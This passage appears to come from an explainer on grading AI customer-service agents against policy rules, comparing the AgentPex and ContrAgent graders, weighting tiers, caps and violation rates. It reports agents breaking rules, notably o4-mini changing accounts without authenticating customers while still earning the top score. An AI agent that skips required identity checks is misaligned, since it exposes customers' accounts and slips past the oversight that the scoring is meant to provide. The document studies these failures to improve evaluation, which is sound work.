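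| GPT-4.1 | 53% → 47% | 40% → 28% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 39% → 13% | 26% → 14% | 18% → 3% |
| o4-mini | 46% → 41% | 38% → 30% | 26% → 12% |

Claude 3.7 scores so low largely because 97% to 99% of its successful runs broke one rule, the ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Without that rule, its second figures become 59%, 26% and 19%, and it moves from last place to first in retail. No other model reached the right outcome on more than 53% of retail tasks, so none could overtake it even if the scoring ignored every rule.

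AgentPex, the grader by Sharma and colleagues, produced the 83% figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first section. The same rule accounted for 449 of the 723 violations that AgentPex found in that model's runs, so the total mostly reflects message formatting. GPT-4.1 broke the rule 29 times, and o4-mini never did.

If all 37 rules have equal weight, a run that breaks only the message rule scores 36/37, or 97%, the same as a run whose only breach is skipping the identity check. Giving the identity check a larger weight helps, but if the score is an average, enough good conduct elsewhere can always make up for a serious breach.

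AgentPex tries to prevent this with a cap. It sorts its graders into three tiers, with weights of 3 for critical, 2 for important and 1 for low priority, and takes their weighted average. The final score cannot be higher than the lowest critical score. Suppose there are only four graders, each scoring out of 100:

| Grader | Weight | Ordinary run | Poor tone | Skipped identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
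| Plan (critical) | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wording and output (critical) | 3 | 85 | 50 | 85 |
| Order of steps (important) | 2 | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| Arguments (important) | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weighted average | | 89.5 | 79 | 79.5 |
| Final score | | 85 | 50 | 79.5 |

Poor tone caps the final score at 50, because the grader that checks wording is classed as critical. Skipping an identity check lowers the score by only 5.5 points, because the grader that checks the order of steps is classed as important. The cap would apply to a skipped identity check only if the plan grader also marked it down. In the real results, o4-mini had the highest overall score of the three models, 62.9, although it was the only one that changed accounts without authenticating the customer.

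These tiers rank kinds of check, but the seriousness of a breach depends on the individual rule. "Verify before changing an account" and "do not write and call a tool in the same message" both concern the order of steps, but breaches of them deserve very different responses. It is therefore better to assign a severity to each rule. In the shop, any breach of R1, R2, R5 or R6 could fail the run, with the number of such runs reported separately. The average would then cover only the less serious rules, where good conduct can reasonably offset a breach.

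It also helps to divide each rule's violations by the number of times the rule applied. The message rule applies to every tool call, while the approval rule applies only to large refunds. If an agent breaks the message rule in 20 of 400 calls and the approval rule in 2 of 4 large refunds, the raw counts are 20 and 2, but the rates are 5% and 50%.

Sharma and colleagues found that AgentPex can penalise an agent twice for breaking one instruction, because it can extract that instruction both as a rule about the order of steps and as a rule about wording. One invented argument in a tool call can likewise count as a bad argument, a departure from the plan and a wrong final state. They suggest merging duplicate rules before scoring and tracing related violations to a single cause. Otherwise, reviewers may get so many alerts that they stop reading them.

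Small differences between scores are harder to trust when a grader's verdicts can vary. ContrAgent gives the same verdict every time it reads the same run. AgentPex uses a language model, and Sharma and colleagues graded each run only once, so they could not say how much a score would change on a second reading. A person who checked 13 of the wording violations AgentPex reported agreed with all of them. Grading a run took about nine model calls and 139 seconds, and cost about two cents. A firm with 10,000 sessions a day would pay about $190 a day, which is affordable for an audit, but grading is too slow to use for blocking tool calls.

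The two methods also cover different rules. For example, AgentPex can judge whether the agent invented information, but ContrAgent cannot check this with its rules about tool calls. A shop could use formulas for every rule it can check from its log and the language model for the rest. It could score the two groups separately so that a change in the model's judgement is not mistaken for a change in the agent.
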